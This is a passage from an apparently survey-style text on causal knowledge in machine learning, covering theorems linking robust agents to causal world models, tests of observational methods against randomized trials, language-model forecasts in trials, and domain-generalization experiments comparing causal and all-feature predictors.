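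The demonstrations were also unusually good, because the learner could see the results the expert acted on. Real experts often know more than their records show. Suppose a system learns from the kidney-stone records without the column for stone size, then chooses open surgery for a patient itself. It will treat its own choice as evidence that the stone is large, and so underestimate the chance of success.

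*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simulation to compare a model that predicts sequences of events with one that has the true causal structure. As confounding increased from zero to the highest level tested, the sequence model's mean squared error rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the causal model's stayed near 0.040. In a related test, better proxies for the hidden confounder cut the causal model's advantage by about half.

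### The argument from robust decisions

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) argues from a system's behaviour instead of its training data. In its example, a doctor who assesses patients' risk moves to a ward where everyone has had a certain treatment. The doctor can't run experiments and has to make good judgements straight away, which requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system that could do the same would need similar knowledge.

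In the formal version, an agent makes a decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Its *regret* is the difference between the best possible expected payoff and its own. A *local intervention* changes the environment by replacing a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as by setting it to a constant, adding 5 to it, or turning yes into no. A mixture applies different local interventions with stated probabilities.

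The paper has three main theorems:

1. If an agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff.
2. If its regret is never more than a small amount δ, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.
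3. Conversely, someone with the true causal model can find the optimal decision under any of these changes, and someone with a slightly inaccurate model can keep regret small.

The first two theorems hold for almost all environments, in the same sense of "almost all" as in the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is an environment where some variable changes how widely payoffs vary but not their average, because the agent's decisions then contain no information about that variable.

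### Recovering an effect from an agent's choices

The proof works by questioning the agent, and the coin models can illustrate its main step. Suppose an agent must forecast whether a patient will recover. A correct forecast of recovery earns 2 points, a correct forecast of no recovery earns 1, and a wrong forecast earns nothing. A researcher tells the agent how they have intervened, but the agent knows nothing else about the patient.

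The researcher gives the patient the drug and then, with probability 1 − q, also prevents recovery by some other means. Writing p for P(recovery | do(drug)), the patient recovers with probability qp. Forecasting recovery therefore earns 2qp on average, and forecasting no recovery earns 1 − qp. The better forecast changes when these are equal:

2qp = 1 − qp, so q = 1/(3p)

The researcher varies q and finds the value at which the agent changes its forecast. An optimal agent will switch at q = 2/3 in model A, where p is 1/2, and at q = 1/3 in model B, where p is 1. The researcher can therefore calculate the drug's effect from the agent's forecasts without asking about it directly.

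To recover the whole causal model, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that affect the payoff directly and work backwards to their causes. At each step they hold other variables fixed, find the point where the decision changes, and solve for one unknown probability. If changing one variable alters the probabilities of another while the rest are held fixed, the graph has an arrow between them.

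An imperfect agent gives less precise answers. If its regret can be up to 0.1 points, it might change its forecast anywhere between q = 0.60 and 0.73 in model A, or between 0.30 and 0.37 in model B, so the researcher can still tell the models apart. Once the possible regret reaches a third of a point, the two ranges meet, and a change at the same value of q may fit both models. Richens and Everitt also ran their method on 1,000 randomly generated environments and showed that it can recover causal models from suboptimal agents.

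### What the theorems assume

The 2024 theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The agent decides well under every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it cannot observe.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.
- The list of variables includes all common causes, and each variable has finitely many values.
- The researcher knows how the payoff depends on the decision and the environment.
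- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, so no single policy is always best.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment.

Telling the agent about the intervention makes its task easier, so this assumption doesn't weaken the conclusion. An agent that copes without the information could ignore it and do just as well.

The last assumption is more restrictive. It holds for a system that diagnoses patients but not for one that treats them, because treatment changes the patient's condition. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that agents must learn a causal model even when their actions affect the environment. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), an earlier version of this research, gives the example of a self-driving car that influences traffic by occupying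 a lane. The later paper also covers environments with several agents and sequences of decisions made with incomplete information.

### Competence at many tasks

General-purpose systems usually impress people by succeeding at many tasks, which is different from succeeding in many altered environments. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that pursues many goals in one environment whose rules never change. The agent sees the full state of the environment, and a goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault.

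Suppose that for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine the probability P of each possible next state after each action, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a next state has a probability of one half and an agent is at least 90% as successful as the best possible agent. The error is then at most about 0.11 if n is 51, and 0.011 if n is 5,001. An agent that can achieve longer goals must therefore have learned a more accurate model. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned one, because the researchers proved that even an optimal agent of this kind can make choices that reveal nothing about these probabilities.

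The model in this theorem gives the effects of the agent's own actions, so it contains some causal knowledge. But Richens and colleagues point out that it contains less than an agent would need to cope with changes to its environment. Suppose an agent manages patients with a fixed set of treatments, and infection and fever usually come and go together. To plan, the agent needs to know how each treatment changes the chances of each combination of infection and fever. Almost any set of such probabilities is compatible with either infection causing fever or fever causing infection. The direction matters if the nurses start giving everyone paracetamol, because this changes the environment and isn't one of the agent's own treatments.

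A long list of completed tasks is therefore weaker evidence of causal knowledge than good decisions after many kinds of change. Both theorems concern what someone could infer from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say their result doesn't show that the agent uses the causal model to plan, or what the agent "knows" in any deeper sense. The result also doesn't guarantee that a language model's written explanations would agree with the causal model implied by its decisions.

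### Whether a system is robust

The 2024 theorems show what follows if an agent is robust, but they give no reason to think that any actual system is. Robustness would be very hard to check fully. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions (leave it alone, flip it, set it to yes or set it to no), so ten such variables have more than a million combinations, even without mixtures. The proof needs only some of these, but testing an agent on them would still mean running or simulating many experiments, and the results might answer the causal question without the agent.

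The theorems also show that some agents cannot be robust. In the forecasting game, when q is 1/2, the best forecast is recovery in model B and no recovery in model A. An agent trained only on patient records can't tell which model is true. If it forecasts recovery, it loses a quarter of a point on average in model A, and if it forecasts no recovery, it loses half a point in model B. Richens and Everitt conclude more generally that an agent cannot learn a causal model, and so cannot adapt to all these changes, if its training data and built-in assumptions don't determine the model. The argument from competence therefore still depends on what the training data contain.

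They do think that training on many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, because it can't generalize without one. As suggestive evidence they cite a 2022 study of a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in training. This shows that predicting sequences can teach a network more than surface patterns. But unlike hospital records, Othello games follow fixed rules, and each recorded move is an action whose effect depends only on the move and the current position.

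A system that copes with fewer kinds of change probably still has some causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect this but have not proved it. For example, if a diagnostic system stayed accurate after several hospitals changed which tests they ordered, that would be evidence that it doesn't depend on doctors' ordering habits. We could infer little from this about what would happen if a new drug altered the disease itself.

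### A theorem against learning causal structure

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, claim that there is a fundamental limit on how well language models can learn to infer causal structure. Their theorem covers supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and learning from examples in a prompt. In the task they study, the model is told which variables correlate and which are independent given others, and has to say whether a causal claim follows from this information.

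The theorem applies to kernel predictors, which score an answer by multiplying a list of fixed features by a list of weights. Let B be the maximum size of the weights and κ the maximum size of the features. If the features of a right and a wrong answer have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, then, according to the theorem, the right answer's score can exceed the wrong one's by at most

Bκ√(2δ)

Roy and Parbhoo estimate that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d² in puzzles with d variables, because the text gets longer while the rival answers still differ by only a few words. If B, κ and the constant of proportionality are all 1, the largest possible gap falls from 0.24 with 6 variables to 0.06 with 24. Keeping the gap fixed as the number of variables grows would therefore require larger and larger weights.

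This result is much narrower than the paper's claim that the failure is "fundamental". It assumes "lazy" training, in which a network's features hardly change. As the paper acknowledges, it does not cover networks that learn new features, and language models learn features during their initial training. The proof also works only if the two sets of features are the same size overall. The paper's measure treats two lists of features in the same proportions as identical, but if one is twice as large, its score will be twice as high. Finally, a model that scores the right answer only 0.06 higher still ranks it first, so a small gap is not an error.

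The theorem isn't specifically about causation either. It would apply equally to a long arithmetic problem or legal contract in which a few words change the answer. The causal part of the argument relies on an example with three variables, where the text fits both a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, and a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃. Both graphs imply exactly the same independences, so no learner that had only the text could distinguish them, although Roy and Parbhoo say that the text contains enough information to do so.

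*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) proves this more basic limit. If all the candidate graphs produce the same observational probabilities, observations carry no information about which graph is true, and no method can do better than guessing. The chain, the fork and the reversed chain are three such graphs, so if they are equally likely, a learner will pick the right one a third of the time. This limit holds for every kind of training, but a system can still solve the puzzles by logic, because it only has to decide whether a causal claim is true in *every* graph that fits the text. For example, the claim that V₁ causes V₃ is true in the chain and false in the fork, so the correct answer is that it doesn't follow.

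The paper's proposed solution leaves the language model unchanged and adds an outside program. The model generates several candidate graphs. The program then prompts it with questions, such as whether V₃ would change if someone set V₁, and raises the probability of the graphs consistent with each answer. This method raised one model's score on the original puzzles from 34 to 93 out of 100, though a small fine-tuned model had already scored 92. On a new set with up to 24 variables, the method did much better than fine-tuning. However, the correct answer to every test puzzle in that set was "no", so always answering "no" would have scored 100%.

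Roy and Parbhoo prove that their method finds the true graph, assuming that the language model answers each question about an intervention correctly more than half the time. But nobody sets V₁ or measures V₃, so the model has only the text of the puzzle. If that text fits both the chain and the fork, it doesn't determine whether setting V₁ would change V₃. Asking about interventions can then identify the true graph only if the model has other information about those variables, such as a report of an experiment on them.

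## The view that a record of correct forecasts of experiments is enough

The views described so far depend on where a model's causal knowledge comes from, while a fourth depends only on whether its answers turn out to be right. A claim about the effect of an action is also a forecast of what a randomized trial would find, so people can check it against trial results. If a method's forecasts have matched the results of many trials on similar questions, a user has reason to trust the next forecast, even if nobody knows how the method works.

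Suppose researchers pick 60 trials at random from all trials of a certain kind, and a method forecasts every result to within an acceptable margin. A method that failed on 5% of such trials would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Someone using the method can therefore be fairly confident, without a causal graph or a list of confounders, that it will also be right about another trial picked the same way.

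This view is also consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the trials in the record are interventions. In the coin example, one drug's patient records can't show whether the drug or a hidden trait causes recovery. But suppose trials had tested 100 drugs with similar records and found that 95 caused the recoveries. It would then be reasonable to expect that the next drug with such records does too. Instead of assuming that there are no hidden confounders, the user has to assume that the new case resembles the scored ones.

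### LaLonde's job-training study

The job-training data used to test causal foundation models come from a 1986 study by the economist Robert LaLonde. He wanted to know whether the statistical methods of the time could reproduce a trial's result without its control group. The trial randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects to either up to a year of training or none. Among the men in LaLonde's sample, training raised 1978 earnings by $886. LaLonde then replaced the untrained men with men from the CPS and PSID surveys and estimated the effect again.

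His estimates for men ranged from a loss of $15,578 to a gain of $1,714. The men in the surveys had earned an average of about $14,000 (CPS) or $19,000 (PSID) in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the men in the trial. Even after adjustment for all the recorded variables, including earlier earnings, training appeared to reduce earnings by $805 with one survey and $1,228 with the other.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got much closer to the trial's result by using a subset of the men with an extra year of earnings data and comparing trainees only with similar survey men. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, applied nine adjustment methods to this subset, for which the trial's estimate is $1,794. With the CPS men, all nine gave positive effects and several came close to the trial's estimate. With the PSID men, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420.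 When Imbens and Xu removed people who had no good counterpart in the other group, the PSID estimates all became negative, while the trial's estimate for the remaining men was +$306. The margins of error were too wide to rule out chance as the cause.

Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, in which they used each method to estimate an effect that must be zero: the effect of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. With both surveys, every method estimated a large negative effect. The variables used in this test had therefore failed to make the groups comparable, and the close match on the CPS data may have been partly luck. They call that dataset an apparent outlier. Even on the CPS data, the methods were much worse at estimating effects for particular kinds of men. One method's estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the CPS men, but only from −$236 to $3,817 with the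 trial's own controls.

### Thirty-two drug trials

Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, built a longer record than a single match by imitating 32 drug trials with US insurance claims. For each trial, they registered an analysis plan in advance, then selected patients who met the trial's entry rules and had just started one of the drugs being compared. They matched the two groups on more than 100 characteristics and compared the patients' later health.

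Most of the results are hazard ratios, which divide the rate of a bad outcome on one treatment by the rate on the other. For example, the LEADER trial of a diabetes drug found a ratio of 0.87. The unadjusted claims data gave 0.57, which greatly exaggerates the benefit. Matching brought the figure to 0.82.

| How closely the claims study imitated the trial | Trials | Correlation with trial results | Estimates within the trial's 95% interval |
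|---|---|---|---|
| Closely | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Less closely | 16 | 0.53 | 50% |
| All | 32 | 0.82 | 66% |

Agreement was good when the claims recorded the treatment and outcome well and patients started treatment in much the same way as in the trial. Some trials began treatment in hospital, where claims don't record drugs. Others made patients stop their existing medicine on entry, which can temporarily make them worse. In IMPACT, a lung-disease trial that did this, the new treatment reduced flare-ups (0.85), but in the claims it appeared to increase them (1.13). The claims estimate isn't necessarily wrong, since it may measure a different effect.

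Wang and Schneeweiss separated close from less close imitations after the fact, so hindsight could partly explain the contrast. But *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 106 comparisons, some of them from the same project. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closer imitations.

A record like this gives the user a realistic margin of error. In the 2023 study, the average difference between claims studies and trials was almost zero, but individual differences were often large. If a similar claims study gave a ratio of 0.80, the spread of those differences implies that a trial would probably find a ratio between 0.55 and 1.18, which ranges from a large benefit to a modest harm. Part of this spread comes from chance in the trials themselves. *Comparative effectiveness and safety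 of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which analysed 29 reviews, also found no significant difference from trials on average but "extreme" differences in 43.2% of comparisons.

### Advertising experiments

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) compared observational estimates with the results of 663 ad experiments on Facebook. Each experiment randomly split users into a test group, who could see an ad, and a control group, who could not. In a typical experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad. For the observational estimates, the researchers ignored the control group and compared test-group users who saw the ad with those who didn't.

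They had more than 5,000 facts about each user and tried two ways of adjusting for them. Propensity matching compares users who had a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad. Double machine learning combines one network that predicts who will see the ad with another that predicts who will respond. The table shows the median lift, the percentage increase in an outcome among people who saw the ad.

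| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually came closer to the experiment's result than an unadjusted comparison did, but not close enough to be useful. Facebook tends to show an ad to people it expects to respond, using details of each ad auction that it doesn't normally keep. Errors were smaller, though still large, for campaigns aimed at new customers, for outcomes that were rare without the ad, and where more users had not seen the ad. This record gives people who use these methods good reason to distrust the next estimate of the same kind.

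### Learning to forecast from past experiments

In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) trained a forecasting model on 2,226 past Facebook experiments, using each as one training example. The inputs described the campaign, including its budget, its industry and its "last-click conversions", meaning purchases or other responses by people who had recently clicked the ad. The target was the number of extra responses per dollar measured in the experiment.

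In these data, ads caused about 69% of last-click conversions on average, and only about half in the travel industry, though advertisers often credit the ad with all of them. The model learned how much to reduce the last-click count for each kind of campaign. Its R² on held-out experiments was 0.88, compared with 0.19 for the raw seven-day count. An R² of 1 means perfect forecasts, and 0 means forecasts no better than predicting the average effect for every campaign. The 0.88 may be slightly inflated because the researchers computed some inputs from the same users as the measured effects.

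A model that forecasts the effects of ads from past experiments probably provides the best evidence for judging causal claims by their record. It gets its causal information from those experiments and does not adjust for confounding. If keen shoppers both click more and respond more to ads, the number of clicks helps to forecast an ad's effect even if clicking causes nothing.

The same study shows how quickly a record can lose its value:

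- With 50 training experiments instead of 2,226, R² was 0.37. With 400 it was 0.72.
- For new campaigns by advertisers already in the training data, it was 0.87. For advertisers the model had never seen, it was 0.72.
- Leaving travel companies out of the training data reduced R² for travel campaigns by 25 percentage points.
- Forecasting across campaign years reduced it by 21.3 points.
- Training on campaigns aimed at existing customers and forecasting those aimed at new ones reduced it by only 0.9 points.

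These differences would have been hard to guess without testing. The forecasts could also become less accurate as people react to them. If advertisers started designing ads to attract clicks, click counts could rise without the ads becoming more effective, and the old experiments would no longer show how much to discount the counts. Gordon and colleagues also warn that last-click counts may be much less informative for search ads, where people often arrive already intending to buy.

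### Where a record runs out

A record of correct forecasts supports new forecasts about similar cases. Of the 106 comparisons in the review by Wang and colleagues, 99 concerned drugs, five surgery and two medical devices. These comparisons would give little reason to trust an estimate about a new operation, and no reason to trust one about a school policy.

Researchers may also have scored a method mainly on easy cases. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials that claims data could plausibly imitate, and they describe their sample as "highly selected". A user therefore can't assume that their correlation of 0.82 applies to every question about a drug. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a follow-up study, found that three features explained much of the disagreement between the trials and their imitations: starting treatment in hospital, stopping earlier treatments on entry, and effects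 that took time to appear. These features help a user decide which past cases a new question resembles, but to use them, the user needs to know how the data arose. The user therefore still needs some of the causal knowledge that a track record was supposed to replace.

A method chosen for its record may also have earned that record by luck. If 32 methods each guess at random whether five treatments help or harm, on average one of them will get all five right. That method still has only an even chance of being right about a sixth treatment. A fair test would fix the method first and then score it on new trials.

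The results may also have been in the model's training text. Suppose a language model is tested on 100 trials, and its training text included reports of 80 of them. If it recalls those 80 and guesses at random the direction of the effect in the other 20, it will get 90 right on average. On a trial that nobody has run yet, its chance of being right is only 50%.

Human analysts can have the same advantage. Almost all the emulations in the Wang and colleagues review came after the trial they imitated, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly available protocol or registration. Analysts who know a trial's result may favor choices that reproduce it, even unintentionally, or leave a failed emulation unpublished. The review cites work by Hemkens and colleagues on observational studies that came out before the corresponding trials. In 16 comparisons, these studies overestimated treatment effects,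 and their mortality estimates differed from the trials' by an average factor of 1.31. The order of publication doesn't explain all of this discrepancy, since the earlier studies didn't set out to imitate a particular trial.

### What a fair score needs

Predicting the direction of an effect can be too easy a test. In the Facebook experiments in *Close Enough?*, 1,160 of the 1,170 statistically significant results were positive. Someone who always predicted that the ad would help would have been right on about 99% of those results without knowing anything about the campaigns.

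The size of an effect matters too, and correlation is a poor measure of whether a method estimates that size accurately. In the 2023 advertising study, last-click conversions per dollar ranked campaigns in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true effects. But they overstated the average effect by a third, and their R² was only 0.19. Correlations can also depend on very few cases. Removing one or two unusual trials from the 2023 drug study gave correlations between 0.44 and 0.86.

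A method should also beat simple rules, such as always forecasting no effect. In the Facebook experiments, that forecast would typically have missed the true lift by about 29 percentage points for early steps, 18 for middle steps and 5 for final steps. Double machine learning did worse, with median errors of 115, 103 and 57 points.

The drug emulations pass this test, though by a smaller margin than their headline figures suggest. Their estimates fell within the trial's 95% interval in 21 of the 32 cases, while a forecast of "no difference" would have done so in 14.

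Scores must also take uncertainty into account, because trial results contain chance errors of their own. One common measure is

z = (trial result − forecast) / √(SE²_trial + SE²_forecast)

Here SE is the standard error, and ratios are first converted to logarithms. Wang and Schneeweiss count a pair as agreeing if z is between −1.96 and 1.96. This allows for chance, but it lets vague forecasts pass. For one kidney-disease trial, the claims data gave a ratio of 0.80 with an interval from 0.52 to 1.26, which covers both a large benefit and a substantial harm. The trial's ratio was 0.61, and the pair counts as agreeing. A better score would check whether 95% intervals contain the truth about 95% of the time and penalize wide ones.

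The best test uses experiments whose results nobody knows yet. Wang and Schneeweiss forecast the results of two trials that were still under way. They forecast a ratio of 0.91 for CAROLINA, where the result was 0.98, and 1.35 for PRONOUNCE, where the result was 1.28. Both forecasts were good, but they are weak evidence because a forecast of no difference (a ratio of 1) would also have fallen within the intervals around the trial results, which were 0.84 to 1.14 and 0.59 to 2.79. Later tests have scored language models and cell models on much larger sets of experiments.

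### Correcting a model with a randomized sample

Researchers who can run a small trial of their own question don't have to rely on a model's record of correct forecasts. Prediction-powered inference lets them use the model's forecasts without assuming they are accurate. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (Ruan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) explains that statisticians first developed the method for datasets in which many outcomes are missing. Suppose a model forecasts that 60% of 10,000 patients will recover. Researchers follow up 200 of them, chosen at random, and find a recovery rate 8 percentage points below the forecast for those 200. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 52%.

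van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, apply this idea to experiments that measure outcomes for only some participants but have forecasts for all of them. A related method uses forecasts to make an ordinary trial more precise. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, estimate the effect as

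(1/N) × [ Σ_treated (Yᵢ − mᵢ)/p − Σ_untreated (Yᵢ − mᵢ)/(1 − p) ]

N is the number of participants, Yᵢ is participant i's outcome and p is the chance of getting the treatment. The forecast mᵢ is a weighted average of the model's predicted outcomes for that participant with and without treatment. If p is one half and the groups are of equal size, the estimate is the average forecast error in the treated group minus the average forecast error in the untreated group.

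The forecasts can't bias this estimate as long as each person's forecast doesn't depend on which group that person ends up in. A coin flip decides whether a person's mᵢ counts in the first sum or the second, so the forecasts cancel out on average over all possible coin flips.

For example, suppose a trial has 100 patients. The 50 mild cases would each stay in hospital for 4 days with a drug and 6 without it, and the 50 severe cases would stay for 14 days with it and 16 without. The true effect is −2 days. Three models make forecasts:

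- The uninformed model forecasts 10 days for everyone.
- The informed model forecasts 6 days for mild cases and 14 for severe ones, and wrongly expects the drug to do nothing.
- The misinformed model confuses mild and severe cases and expects the drug to add 4 days. Its average forecasts are 15 days for mild cases and 5 for severe ones.

If each group has 25 mild and 25 severe cases, all three models lead to the right answer. With the misinformed model, treated patients' stays are 9 days longer than forecast in severe cases and 11 days shorter in mild ones, which averages −1 day. Untreated patients' stays are 11 days longer than forecast in severe cases and 9 days shorter in mild ones, which averages +1 day, so the difference between the groups is −2 days.

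Now suppose that, by chance, 30 of the 50 treated patients are severe cases, compared with 20 of the 50 untreated.

| Model | Its own forecast of the effect | Corrected estimate, balanced groups | Corrected estimate, unbalanced groups | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Informed | 0 | −2 | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| Misinformed | +4 | −2 | +2 | 2.0 |

The corrected estimate averages −2 over all possible coin flips, whichever model the researchers use, but a bad model makes it less precise. With the misinformed model, they would need 400 patients to get the precision that the uninformed model gives with 100. The informed model makes the estimate much more precise, even though it is wrong about the drug, because it predicts which patients will have long stays. The gain is much smaller with real patients, who differ in many ways that no model can forecast.

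Researchers can also limit the loss of precision from a bad model. Lowe and colleagues pass the language model's forecasts to a second model, fitted to the trial's own data, which can give them no weight if they are useless. Ruan and colleagues give the forecasts more weight where they track real outcomes more closely.

Lowe and colleagues tried their method on a trial that made randomly chosen scientific papers free to read to see whether this increased citations. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, read the abstracts and judged which of two papers would get more citations. In one setting, using these judgments improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers. The model was less useful when asked to predict outcomes directly. In another of their studies, it predicted that none of the defendants in a set of drug cases would reoffend.

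Random assignment justifies the causal claim here, so the method doesn't help when nobody can run a trial. It can also fail if the model has already seen the results. If a model had memorized how often each paper was cited, its forecasts would already include any effect of free access. Every forecast error would be zero, and so would the estimated effect. Researchers can avoid this by recording the forecasts before they assign the treatment.

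## Do predictors built on causes work better in new settings?

If only causal relations stay stable across settings, a predictor that uses only the causes of an outcome should work better in a new hospital or country than one that uses every recorded variable. Researchers can test this without running experiments by training both kinds of predictor in some places and testing them in others. So far, the results have mostly favored the predictors that use every variable.

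### Tests on images

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared test for methods meant to help image classifiers work in new environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven datasets, each time keeping one environment, such as cartoons, for the final test. Ordinary training (ERM) classified 67.0% of the test images correctly on average. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every environment, averaged 66.0%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point.

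IRM scored 70% on Colored MNIST and ERM scored 59%, but only when the researchers chose each method's settings with data from the test environment. Without those data, both scored about 52%. Colored MNIST is also the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment changes the link between image and label. In the other six, a new environment changes how the images look but probably not which label is right, so they are a limited test of whether discarding unstable correlations helps.

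### Sixteen tasks with named features

A pixel isn't obviously a cause or an effect of anything, so image tests can't directly compare causes with other inputs. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used tables of records, where each column has a meaning. Their 16 tasks include predicting people's incomes, whether they voted and whether they died in hospital. In the income task, they tested models on New England after training them on other regions of the United States.

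They sorted the columns using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. A *causal* feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. An *arguably causal* feature plausibly affects the outcome, but the influence is uncertain or may also run the other way. An *anti-causal* feature is almost certainly an effect of the outcome. For predicting whether someone has diabetes, they sorted the 25 features like this:

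| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Only arguably causal | 13 | weight, diet, exercise, household income |
| Anti-causal | 6 | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, past stroke |
| Other | 2 | state, year of the survey |

Weight is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can make people gain weight.

For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained models on the causal features, on the causal and arguably causal features together, and on all features. They used up to 23 methods, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and IRM, and trained about 42,000 models in all. They chose each method's settings by its accuracy on held-out records from the training environments. They then measured accuracy in the training environments and in the new one, and called the difference the shift gap.

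In all 16 tasks, the best models using all features were at least as accurate as the best causal models in both the original and new settings, allowing for the margin of error. In seven tasks, the causal models also lost significantly more accuracy in the new setting. They lost less in only one, hospital mortality, where they predicted the more common outcome for almost everyone.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Models that used only these features did no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

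Methods designed to find stable or causal features didn't help either. In the eight tasks with enough training environments to use them, IRM and related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which looks for causes by testing which relations are stable, reported causes in only one of six tasks.

Nastl and Hardt may have put some features in the wrong group, so they repeated the tests with single features added or removed and with hundreds of random sets of features. Only one task had sets that clearly beat the full set of features. In that task, models predicted whether pupils using an online tutoring system at new schools would answer correctly, and they did better without the feature for which skill a problem tested. But the skill is surely a cause of whether a pupil answers correctly, so this exception doesn't favour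 causal predictors.

These results compare the best models for each set of features. *When Shifts Happen*, a set of conference slides by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, gives figures for individual methods with the same three feature sets. The table shows accuracy in new environments.

| Method | Causal | Causal and arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
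| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal features, and the neural network did slightly better without the rest. This is strong evidence against restricting a model to the few features that are clearly causes, but much weaker evidence for including every available feature.

### Why the theory can still be right

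As Nastl and Hardt point out, their results don't contradict the theory, which is about the worst case. If the records include all the direct causes of an outcome, and those causes produce it in the same way everywhere while everything else may change by any amount, the rule that uses only the causes has the smallest possible worst-case error. It can still have a larger error than other rules in most places where anyone would use it.

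Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate this with a simple model of skin cancer:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise + shift

X₄ = Y + noise

X₁ and X₂ are causes of the disease, and X₃ and X₄ are symptoms. Each noise term has a variance of 1. The shift is zero in the training population and t in the new one, perhaps because the first symptom looks different on a different skin tone. The causes are also more common in the new population, but this does not make any of the models below less accurate. The table gives each model's average squared error in the new population.

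| Inputs | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causes and X₄ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

In the model with all four inputs, the shift counts as a sign of disease and adds t/3 to each prediction. This error grows without limit as t increases, but the model still beats the causes-only model until t reaches about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. For larger shifts, the best set of inputs still includes a symptom, X₄, because its relation to the disease hasn't changed. Choosing inputs with a stable relation to the disease therefore gives a different set from choosing only its causes. Similarly, in Nastl and Hardt's simulations, using all features was best unless a strong shift affected only the anti-causal features.

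The theory also assumes that the records include every direct cause, which is rarely true. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy et al., 2025) attributes the success of models that use all features to hidden confounders that are more common in some places than others. Features that aren't causes can help by standing in for the missing causes.

For example, suppose that 30% of frail patients die and 5% of others, but nobody records frailty. If 20% of patients are frail at one hospital and 60% at another, the death rates are 10% and 20%. A model trained at the first hospital using only recorded causes of death that are equally common at both would predict 10% at the second too. If every frail patient walks with a stick and no other patient does, a model trained on stick use would predict the correct death rate at both hospitals, even though taking the sticks away would not prevent any deaths.

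### Were the causal features stable?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that several of the features Nastl and Hardt called causal were not stable. They examined three tasks in which the causal models had done especially badly. In the income task, the relations of place of birth and race to income changed a great deal between environments. In a task about public health insurance, the same was true of age and of difficulties with vision or thinking. Many non-causal features hardly changed, so it isn't surprising that they helped.

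Machlanski and colleagues infer that the causal features were either misclassified or confounded. The features may also have been an incomplete set of causes. The theory guarantees stability only for the complete set, because one cause's relation to the outcome can change when another cause becomes more common. Under any of these explanations, the theory's conditions did not hold for the features Nastl and Hardt used, which supports their conclusion that the conditions are unrealistic for data of this kind. A user could drop features that vary across the training environments, but can't check whether the remaining features are stable in a place that has no records yet.

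The reply also includes a simulation in which the causal predictor wins:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

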